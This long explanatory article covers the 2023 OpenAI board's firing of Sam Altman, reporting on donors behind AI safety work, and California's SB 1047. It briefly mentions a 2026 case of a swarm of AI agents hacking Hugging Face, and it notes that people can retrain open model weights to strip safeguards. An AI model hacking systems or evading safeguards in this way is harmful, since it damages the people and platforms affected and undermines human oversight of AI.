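On Friday 17 November 2023, a month after Andreessen published his manifesto, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. He had his job back by the following Wednesday. Within hours of the firing, people in the technology industry were calling it an attack by effective altruists on AI progress. The directors had said almost nothing about their reasons, and most of the evidence about those reasons came out between 2024 and 2026.

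### Five days

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, benefits all humanity. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm to raise money, and Microsoft later invested $13 billion. The nonprofit's board still controlled the whole organization. Most board members held no shares, and the board's duty was to the mission, not to investors. A majority of the board could remove a fellow member without warning.

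The only reason OpenAI (2023) gave in the announcement was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job. They gave no examples. Altman had a few minutes' notice, and Microsoft had little more. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, the company's president, lost his position as chairman and resigned the same day.

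The next day there were rumours but no explanation. An OpenAI executive said that the decision was "not made in response to malfeasance", according to The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* (2023). On Sunday Altman went to the office to negotiate and posted a photograph of his visitor's badge. His 5 p.m. deadline passed without a deal, according to the journalist Max Read's timeline of the weekend. Late that night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

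On Monday Microsoft hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research team. About 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, who had voted to fire Altman. He wrote that he deeply regretted taking part. On Tuesday night the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board made up of Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, the economist Larry Summers, and Adam D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat.

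### The directors' ties to effective altruism

The four directors who fired Altman were Sutskever, D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Toner and McCauley had strong ties to EA, although OpenAI had told a journalist in September that none of its directors were effective altruists. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the Georgetown University think tank where she was director of strategy. McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, sat on the board of Effective Ventures, and William MacAskill had named her that year among the movement's "senior figures". Both women were also on the board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, another EA-linked group. Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) described these connections and noted OpenAI's denial.

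Semafor also said D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, had deep ties to the movement, but the evidence was thin. He had worked with Dustin Moskovitz at Facebook, sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company and expressed similar worries about AI. Sutskever feared misaligned AI and had once burned a wooden effigy of it in front of colleagues, but nobody has shown that he belonged to the movement.

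### Two creeds

Accelerationists reacted first. Eight hours after the firing, a young founder posted about a "doomer terrorist" attack. Dodds collected other posts: Andreessen wrote "E/Acc!", an Elon Musk fan account announced that the doomers had won, and Guillaume Verdon predicted that nobody would trust doomers again. In these posts, none of them discussed whether Altman had misled his board.

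The Free Press soon described the episode as "an ideological contest between two competing visions of the future", with effective altruists on one side and e/acc on the other. An unnamed source told its reporter that almost all the employees who had threatened to quit were of the e/acc mindset. The Daily Beast blamed a "tiny group of doomsayers". Writers who disliked the industry described the same two camps but blamed the other side. *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, in Scientific American, called Altman's return a "resounding victory" for effective accelerationists, won by very rich people who disliked a nonprofit's personnel decision.

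Dodds also opened with a battle between camps, but a person familiar with the board's thinking told him that existential risk had played little part in the firing. The person said the directors were mainly concerned that Altman was centralising power and making it impossible for them to supervise him.

### What the directors had against Altman

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings. The lawyers concluded that the old board's announcement had been accurate and that the firing resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, and that his conduct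 "did not mandate removal".

This is strong but limited evidence against the account of the firing as a conflict between two creeds. OpenAI never published the full report, as OODA Loop (2024) noted, and the committee that commissioned it then expressed full confidence in Altman. The summary also left out what he had done to lose the directors' trust.

Toner supplied some of the missing detail in May 2024, saying that Altman had kept information from the board about the launch of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund. She also said that two executives had described "psychological abuse" by Altman and had shown the directors screenshots of what the executives considered lying and manipulation.

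Much more emerged from Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission by becoming a business. Lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath on 1 October 2025, and extracts appeared online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors, most likely at D'Angelo's request. He began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever recommended dismissal, which he had been considering for at least a year but had thought unfeasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Three directors left during 2023, reducing the board from nine members to six, so four votes were enough to dismiss Altman. These departures explain the timing of the firing without any alarming discovery in the laboratory.

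Others gave similar testimony at the trial in spring 2026. Toner cited "a pattern of behavior" involving honesty, candour and resistance to oversight, Fortune (2026) reported. Murati said that Altman told one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Another witness, a former director who had voted for the firing, used the phrase quoted in the title of Atkins's *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (2026).

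These witnesses are less independent of each other than they look. Murati supplied most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo and several of its stories. He had not checked the stories with the other people involved because, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He now thinks second-hand knowledge should lead to further investigation. Both Sutskever and Murati have founded rival AI companies. But Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI when he testified and thought it was probably paying his lawyers, so he also had reasons to go easy on it.

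Altman denied the central charge. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he told the court, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, and he attributed some of the conflict to misunderstandings. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The case was about OpenAI's charitable mission, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman had been honest with his directors.

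### Where safety came in

Some of the complaints did involve safety. OpenAI had an internal board that reviewed new models before release. According to Futurism, Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip this review. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI launched eleven days before the firing. Sutskever's memo included the episode, but he admitted he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or what Altman had wanted. Toner said Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

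These are complaints about honesty on matters of safety. A director who thought AI could not cause human extinction could still make them. They don't show that the board thought OpenAI was moving too fast or was about to lose control of a model. This also explains how WilmerHale could rule out product safety as a cause even though the directors had argued about safety reviews, among other things.

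The distinction isn't absolute, because people who think a technology could kill everyone have more reason to worry about whether the person building it is honest. According to Reuters, Sutskever testified that Altman's behaviour was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI.

The best evidence for a clash of beliefs comes from the weekend after the firing. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, in effect, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. The directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea but recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly because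 Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

Few corporate boards would consider either possibility. But OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, the company would stop competing with it and start helping it. The directors were taking this commitment seriously, though employees and investors had apparently regarded it as symbolic. Their behaviour that weekend shows that some of them gave little weight to the company's survival, but it is much weaker evidence of why they had fired Altman.

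### Why the wrong story travelled

The story of two creeds was right that Toner and McCauley were close to EA, but wrong about where almost everyone else stood. Sutskever wrote the case against Altman, probably at D'Angelo's request, and Murati supplied most of the evidence. Sutskever had at one point supported removing Toner from the board. In October 2023 she had published a paper that praised Anthropic for delaying its chatbot, and he thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director.

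Altman was an odd champion for accelerationists, since he had signed the statement on extinction that May and had asked governments to regulate AI. Shear fit the other side better, because he had said he would cut the pace of AI development from a ten to a two. The Daily Beast took that remark as proof of the board's motives. But when Shear accepted the job, he wrote that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety, and that he had their support for selling OpenAI's models.

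The employees' revolt can also be explained without ideology. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and the firing put the sale at risk. Many were also loyal to Altman or appalled by how the board had treated him. The Free Press's claim about their beliefs is based on one anonymous source.

The directors helped the story spread by accusing Altman of dishonesty and then refusing to say what he had lied about, which left others to guess. Toner's career was easy to look up, but Sutskever had sent his memo as a disappearing email because he feared leaks. The collapse of FTX had already given readers a story about effective altruists wrecking a company, and accelerationists had spent a year inventing names for the supposed culprits. Two days before the firing, OpenAI's staff had been worrying about being seen as effective altruists.

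Some of the people telling the story also stood to benefit from it. Investors could lose a great deal of money, and "doomers" were easier to argue against than a board with specific complaints. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb and an ally of Altman, had sent a journalist negative information about the directors. But people with no stake in OpenAI repeated the story too, including critics who wanted to show that strange beliefs drove the whole industry. Shear had publicly denied the story by Monday, but his denial made little difference.

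### The cost to effective altruism

Vinod Khosla, whose firm was OpenAI's first venture investor, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" for endangering a future of free doctors and nearly free tutors in *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. A week earlier, according to Semafor, he had told a conference that nobody should care about OpenAI's unusual structure.

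Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that if Altman's firing was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had "torched $80B of value" and investors would sue (Roberts, 2023). *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, the Fortune column that quoted him, opened by comparing Altman's company with Bankman-Fried's. Roberts admitted that nobody knew how much EA had contributed to the crisis, but thought it a safe bet that the movement would become even less popular.

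Criticism from inside effective altruism was more damaging. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had given millions to EA-linked groups and invested in AI startups, told Semafor that the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes" and that the world should not rely on them. His point holds even if the directors were right about Altman. They had the legal power to fire him, but employees could leave and Microsoft could hire them, and the board had no effective response. According to Truthdig, some effective altruists thought the affair might hurt their reputation as much as FTX had.

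No survey measured how far founders' and investors' opinions of EA fell that week, and some of the loudest critics already disliked it. But people kept linking EA to the firing even after evidence against the link emerged. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever in October 2025, she asked whether Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, whether Open Philanthropy was associated with Holden Karnofsky, and whether Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Sutskever's lawyer objected that the questions were a waste of time.

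## Reporting on who pays for AI safety work, 2023–2026

Reporters in Washington had been asking about Open Philanthropy for two years when OpenAI's lawyer questioned Ilya Sutskever about it in October 2025. Brendan Bordelon, who covered technology lobbying for Politico, reported in October 2023 that the foundation was paying for AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Other writers then added up its grants. In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, used their totals to argue that a few rich donors had manufactured the public's fear of AI.

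### Fellows in Congress

Open Philanthropy funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a new nonprofit that trains specialists and places them as fellows in government offices or think tanks for a year or two. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reported that more than a dozen of them were working on AI. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was leading an inquiry into AI rules with three colleagues, who each had a fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license AI developers, had one who came straight from OpenAI. Others worked for the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments and for two committees that were drafting AI rules. The arrangement was legal because a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of people on loan to the government.

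Many of Politico's sources saw a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had been an early backer of OpenAI, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. The AI researcher Deborah Raji argued that a licensing system would entrench existing monopolies because only a few large companies could cope with it. Other critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention to long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict AI companies sooner.

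Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation. According to The New American, he said its founders had started the fellowship as consultants to the foundation while they set up their own legal entity, and he denied that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows.

This answers the suspicion that a donor was picking staff for particular senators, but a donor can also influence policy by deciding which subjects to fund. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that most of the fellows specialised in AI or biotechnology, two of Open Philanthropy's main concerns, and that Horizon began with $2.9 million from the foundation. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which argues for donating to Horizon, reports that every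 fellow who finished the programme has stayed in policy or public service. Admirers can rightly take this as a sign of good training, and critics as a sign of lasting influence.

Bordelon showed who paid the fellows and where they worked, but did not show that any of them changed a bill for a donor's sake. The practice was not unusual. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) described how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid staff in the White House science office while Schmidt was heavily invested in AI companies. In December 2023, Bordelon also reported that Google, Microsoft and other companies were paying for AI fellows in Congress through a scientific association.

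Outlets retold the first story according to their politics. The left-wing talk show The Young Turks (2023) told viewers about a billionaire-backed network, while the right-wing Daily Caller News Foundation called the same foundation "left-wing". *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) described fellows in "Senate Democratic offices", but two of Schumer's three colleagues, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, are Republicans.

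### From a conflict of interest to a charge of censorship

Bordelon's next big story, in December 2023, was about RAND, a think tank that has advised the government since the 1940s. RAND had received about $16 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on advanced AI and related technology. Its staff had also helped write President Biden's executive order on AI, especially the requirement that developers of the most powerful models report their training and safety tests. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that its job was to research critical topics and share the results, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023).

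In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, used these findings to allege censorship, whereas Bordelon had written about donors and conflicts of interest. Cruz wrote to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, that the Biden administration saw AI rules as an opportunity to "spy on Americans and restrict speech" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He presented RAND's work on AI as the next stage of a campaign to censor conservatives on social media, and called the government's safety standards "woke".

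Cruz's best evidence was that Biden's order contained all six policies a RAND official had recommended to Congress. But the official made those recommendations in public testimony about six weeks before Biden signed the order, so opponents had a chance to read them and object. Cruz also called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of AI companies, although most of its money came from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. He described Matheny as a trustee of Anthropic, a post Matheny had left in December 2023.

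In February 2024, Politico ran a story about two nonprofits that had begun to lobby Congress, and its headline called people worried about AI "doomsayers". Schonauer (2024), in *AI Doomsayers Funded by Billionaires Are Ramping Up Their Efforts*, repeated the label and relayed the view of many critics that the lobbying was a smokescreen for avoiding regulation and competition. *Once You See the Big Tech Bias*, an essay by a sceptic of the technology industry, objected that Politico could have called the "doomsayers" AI safety advocates.

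### Adding up the grants

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, estimated that effective altruist organisations had spent half a billion dollars on existential risk from AI since 2014. Her estimate appeared in Techdirt's *2023*, a review of that year's AI coverage. Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy. She added up grants listed on funders' websites and in public donation databases, leaving out those for more immediate problems such as privacy, fairness and jobs.

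Her estimate is plausible for what it covers. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, puts Open Philanthropy's grants for alignment research at $336 million. Half a billion dollars over ten years averages $50 million a year, though the funders gave much more in the later years. By comparison, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to Lazzaro.

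The later totals are much larger, mainly because they count different things.

| Total | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | Weiss-Blatt, December 2023 | Grants on existential risk from AI since 2014 |
| $883 million | Weiss-Blatt, later | A second summary of public data |
| $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion | Weiss-Blatt, later | The first two totals plus $665 million for the Future of Life Institute |
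| $43 billion | Bull Moose Project, 2026 | All giving by a wider group of donors, plus future pledges |

Weiss-Blatt explained the third step in a post on X that is saved in *Test Information Space*, a collection of bookmarks. Nearly all of the $665 million came from one gift of cryptocurrency by Vitalik Buterin in 2021. The institute received this money, whereas the other figures are for money that funders gave away. The institute makes grants itself and also works on nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Adding the full $665 million to other funders' grants therefore includes money that had not yet been spent and some that had nothing to do with AI. The gift also contradicts Weiss-Blatt's earlier statement that Elon Musk had supplied nearly 90% of the institute's funds.

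The largest total comes from *The $43 Billion Machine*, by the conservative advocacy group Bull Moose Project. About 86% of it is money that donors have promised but not yet given, much of it from Anthropic's founders. The rest includes $3.9 billion in grants from Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and those grants funded far more than AI safety. The foundation is a major funder of global health and animal welfare, as Smith (2026) noted in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The Bull Moose figure may be useful for studying a group of rich donors, but most of it does not measure spending on AI safety.

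Even an accurate total would not show what the recipients do. In November 2025 Coefficient Giving gave $36 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. OpenAI's allies had spent months attacking the donors behind such groups, but in the summer of 2026 the company brought in Redwood to help analyse how a swarm of AI agents had hacked the software platform Hugging Face.

Weiss-Blatt (2026) found evidence of coordinated messaging. *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* reports that the Future of Life Institute gave $500,000 to the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns about technology's effects on society, partly for "messaging cohesion within the AI X-risk community". Weiss-Blatt also reported that Stop AI, a protest group convinced that AI will kill everyone, was a small band of volunteers without rich backers.

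### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a phrase that echoes President Eisenhower's warning about a military-industrial complex. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks cited Weiss-Blatt's map of hundreds of organisations and her estimate that a few donors had put more than $1 billion into the cause. The donors were Moskovitz, Buterin, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried. Weiss-Blatt had described a movement organised from the top down, and Sacks claimed that its "propaganda money" had changed public opinion.

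His evidence was a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The gap could have many causes, including censorship in China and different experiences of economic growth. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 includes the same figures and shows that Canadians (40%) and the Dutch (36%) are about as doubtful as Americans. It also shows that American optimism rose by four percentage points between 2022 and 2024, when the donors were supposedly turning people against AI. Bankman-Fried's foundation had stopped making grants before most people had heard of ChatGPT.

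Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that AI had enormous potential and also posed "unprecedented risks", a view it said leaders of both parties shared. Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes about effective altruism, called the network "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt had portrayed it, and said that most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs. Weiss-Blatt later made a similar point in her newsletter, writing that the public was neither concerned nor mobilised after years of "human extinction" narratives, according to a summary on Reletter. If she is right, the donors' spending did very little to make the public fear extinction.

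The slogan spread anyway. Sacks used the same argument in his quarrel with Anthropic, and Breitbart and the New York Post took up the theory enthusiastically, Futrelle wrote. Breitbart claimed that "far-left" billionaires were using effective altruism to hand control of AI to "globalists", a charge that a list of grants could not support.

### Who pays the reporters

The dispute reached newsrooms through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit launched in 2022. Tarbell pays early-career reporters to cover AI at established news organisations and gives grants for individual stories. Bloomberg, Time, The Verge and the Los Angeles Times have hosted its fellows.

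In October 2025, NBC News published *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits*, written by a Tarbell fellow. The article reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, as part of its court battle with Musk, and that the nonprofits called the demands intimidation. OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter. The Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story, was also one of Tarbell's funders, and NBC quietly added a note about the connection.

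OpenAI's complaint was fair, because readers should know when a group in a story helps pay the reporter's salary. But the funding did not change the fact that OpenAI's lawyers had sent the subpoenas, and according to Tani, the company was not frustrated with the reporting itself.

Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, told Tani that there was a "strict firewall" between the centre's donors and its journalists. He said that Tarbell never directs assignments, coverage or angles, and that the host newsroom has full control. Coefficient Giving, another Tarbell funder, said it took no part in coverage decisions. People at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company also said that fellows answered to their own editors, though none would discuss the arrangement on the record.

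A firewall can stop a donor from changing a story, but it does not affect how Tarbell selects its fellows or why donors want more reporting on AI. Tani thought the fellows had produced newsworthy scoops, some positive about AI and others critical of OpenAI or Anthropic, but he advised editors to be cautious about staff whose outside funder had a point of view. Semafor, where he works, had briefly hosted a fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work.

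Conservative outlets made the argument less cautiously. Around the time Tani was reporting, the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* examined Tarbell's donors, though it acknowledged that fellows' stories went through the same fact-checking as their colleagues' work. In May 2026 the Breitbart columnist John Nolte attacked Tarbell under a headline about a left-wing group paying the "full salaries" of 80 journalists. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* calculated that the centre's grants averaged more than $7,600 an article and reached as much as $20,000. Those sums are large for a freelance article, but an investigation can take months. The size of a grant also does not show whether the resulting article is slanted. A better test for slant would compare fellows' articles with those their colleagues wrote about the same companies.

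OpenAI has also put money into the media. It bought TBPN, a daily technology talk show, and placed it under Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, according to *AI populism's safety problem* in Transformer, which is itself a Tarbell project. The Decoder called the purchase "Lobbying dressed up as journalism".

In July 2026 OpenAI promised another $5 million, plus $3 million in technology credits, to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news. Tom Rubin, an OpenAI executive, said the company was committed to such partnerships because they showed that AI "can benefit society", according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). In September OpenAI (2026) announced a programme with journalism schools in New York and at Northwestern University. The Columbia Journalism Review noted that Facebook and Google had each committed more than $250 million to journalism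 over three years, but Facebook's parent company later wound down most of its deals. A newsroom that relies on such money has a reason to be careful with the donor, even if no one asks it to be.

### From a few donors to a manufactured fear

Sacks was right that the money came from a few people. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that groups such as Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". But the campaign for lighter rules also depends on a few rich backers, so a short list of donors can't prove that worry about AI is fake without proving the same about enthusiasm for it. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* reports that Marc Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are among the donors to a political network connected to Build American AI, which launched a $10 million campaign for a single national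 AI policy.

Until recently, little of the donors' money paid for messages to the public, which is evidence against the claim that they manufactured public fear. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI grants, wrote as lukeprog that progress on the worst AI risks came mostly from people working behind the scenes for years, and that public argument was a small part of what was needed. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reported that donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to persuade elite institutions.

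Sacks's description is more accurate now than it was of the years before he wrote it. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month on them. A fellowship in Berkeley requires its video makers to devote 60% of their work during the eight-week programme to AI's effects on society. The videos on the channel of ControlAI, a British campaign group, drew about 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. Industry advertising and OpenAI's talk show are also attempts to persuade the public.

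View counts do not measure whether AI safety messages persuade people. In experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe make people more worried about it, so a campaign that reached enough people could have an effect. But the Seismic Foundation, which markets AI safety to the public, found that people still ranked existential risk below their other worries about AI, including lost jobs and damaged relationships. Industry spending has not won much public goodwill either, since surveys find widespread concern about AI.

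Sacks also needed to rule out other explanations for the public's distrust. The American Prospect (2026), a left-wing magazine, guessed that people had turned against AI because technology companies forced it on them and billionaires promoted a machine that would take their jobs and double their power bills. That guess fits the worries about jobs better than Sacks's theory does. If the donors had created the public's fear, people would probably worry most about the danger the donors paid to publicise.

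The reporting on funding does not establish whether the danger from AI is real. For example, governments spent heavily to make people afraid of smoking, and that fear was justified.

Bordelon's reporting supports the narrower claim that a few donors helped decide which specialists advised Congress and which AI problems got expert attention. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money had polarised the field. She said policymakers now either embrace AI safety or, like the Trump administration, push back against it, while AI's effects on civil rights get too little attention. Donors can influence politicians and experts in this way without changing many voters' minds.

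### What disclosure would settle

Much of this reporting was possible because safety donors publish their grants. Weiss-Blatt took her totals from their websites, and Cruz's footnotes cite Open Philanthropy's grant pages and Horizon's public lists of fellows and board members. Lazzaro's description of the foundation as "covertly wielding influence" is therefore misleading, although few people in Congress would have looked up who was paying a colleague. Companies must report their federal lobbying spending, but American law generally does not require think tanks to name their donors.

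Exact sums would show how much each group depends on a donor. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists eleven funders, most with years but none with amounts, and the Washington Examiner could report only that one of them had given between $100,000 and $1 million. The terms of a grant also matter, because a general donation leaves a group freer than money for "messaging cohesion" does. Readers also need this information in the articles it concerns. The Inquirer article about safety campaigners, which came from The Washington Post, disclosed the Post's content partnership with OpenAI. NBC's note about Tarbell would have been more useful if it had appeared from the start.

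Financial records cannot show why people fear AI. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, record which messages about AI they saw, and check whether their opinions changed afterwards.

Disclosure would be most useful for tracking conflicts as they change. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports that in 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He can no longer profit from the shares, but a charity that holds them has more to give away if Anthropic does well. Smith expected Coefficient Giving to become one of the two main channels for donations from people made rich by Anthropic's and OpenAI's stock-market listings, though Berger said it was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Groups that scrutinise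 AI companies may soon rely on money that grows with those companies' share prices. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and criticised its safety practices, has warned of "a real risk" of many people in AI safety being "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose solutions that would hurt those companies too much.

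## California's SB 1047 and the campaign money that followed, 2024–2026

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill requiring developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophe. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the one-sentence statement on extinction, sponsored it through its lobbying arm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Two years later Andreessen Horowitz, which had fought the bill, and Anthropic, which had given it lukewarm support, were funding opposing sides in the congressional elections.

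### What the bill would have required

The version that passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. GPT-4's training had probably used about a fifth as many operations. A company that retrained someone else's covered model became responsible for the new version if the retraining used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the computing thresholds.

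The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The clause closest to the fear of runaway AI covered harm on that scale by a model acting with little human oversight, if a person who did the same thing would be committing a serious crime.

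Under SB 1047, before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. Before releasing it, the developer had to test whether it could cause or help cause a critical harm, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. Developers also had to hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" that wrote the large companies' existing promises into law, ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reported.

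Only the state attorney general could enforce these duties. The fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations, according to the law firm Pillsbury. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, the maximum was about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Amendments in August 2024 limited these fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

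### Jail, and the effective altruists

The state Senate passed an early version of SB 1047 in May 2024 with one vote against. Organised opposition grew over the summer, led by Garry Tan's startup incubator, Y Combinator, and Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz. In June, Y Combinator and about 140 startup founders sent legislators a letter opposing the bill.

The most alarming claim was that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how others might misuse their software. Early drafts did require developers to certify to the state, under penalty of perjury, that they had followed the rules. But perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath or its legal equivalent, so a founder who made an honest mistake would not have committed it. Wiener removed the perjury clause in August anyway, which left the bill with no criminal penalties.

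Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary published two days before the veto, listed several provisions that opponents had misdescribed, including those on perjury, the "kill switch", how confident developers had to be that a model was safe, and which developers the bill covered. Most of the founders who signed Y Combinator's letter ran companies that had no prospect of spending $100 million on one training run, but they could still reasonably worry about the bill's effect on the larger companies whose models they used.

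Opponents also said that effective altruists had written the bill. This was partly true. The Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's three sponsors, had taken money from Open Philanthropy and FTX, and in California sponsors usually help to draft bills. But the other two sponsors were Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality, and Encode Justice, the youth group. Critics also discovered that Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, had co-founded a company that sold AI safety testing and might gain customers from the law. He gave up his stake. The conflict of interest was a good reason to read the auditing rules closely, regardless of effective altruism's role in the bill.

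Sunny Gandhi (2024) argued in *California shouldn’t buy Big Tech talking point* that people were wrong to treat the bill as a contest between innovation and regulation. He was Encode Justice's head of political affairs, so he had a side to promote.

### Better objections

The bill was hardest on companies that let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A company can block a user who asks its chatbot for help with a weapon, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, and those people can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The legislature dealt with part of this problem by applying the shutdown rule only to copies the developer controls. It did not say how much care a company must take over copies it has given away. Meta, the largest American company to release its main models this way, could have complied with every clear rule and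 still not known whether a court would find that it had taken enough care.

Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* collected statements from people with this worry. Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation wrote that developers would have to "assume indefinite liability" for hostile retraining of their models. He overstated the case, since a developer who had taken reasonable care would not have broken the law, and someone who spent more than $10 million on retraining would usually have taken over responsibility. The real difficulty was cheap retraining, which can remove safeguards for far less than $10 million and would have left the original developer responsible for the result. Supporters answered that a company that could not make its model safe to give away should not give it away. To people who think open models are the best protection against a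 few companies controlling AI, supporters were conceding that the bill would keep some models from being released openly.

Critics also objected that a model's size is a poor measure of its danger. A small model trained on the right biological data might be more useful to a terrorist than a huge one that writes marketing copy. Engineers also keep finding cheaper ways to build equally capable models. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that competed with leading American ones and said its final training run had cost less than $6 million.

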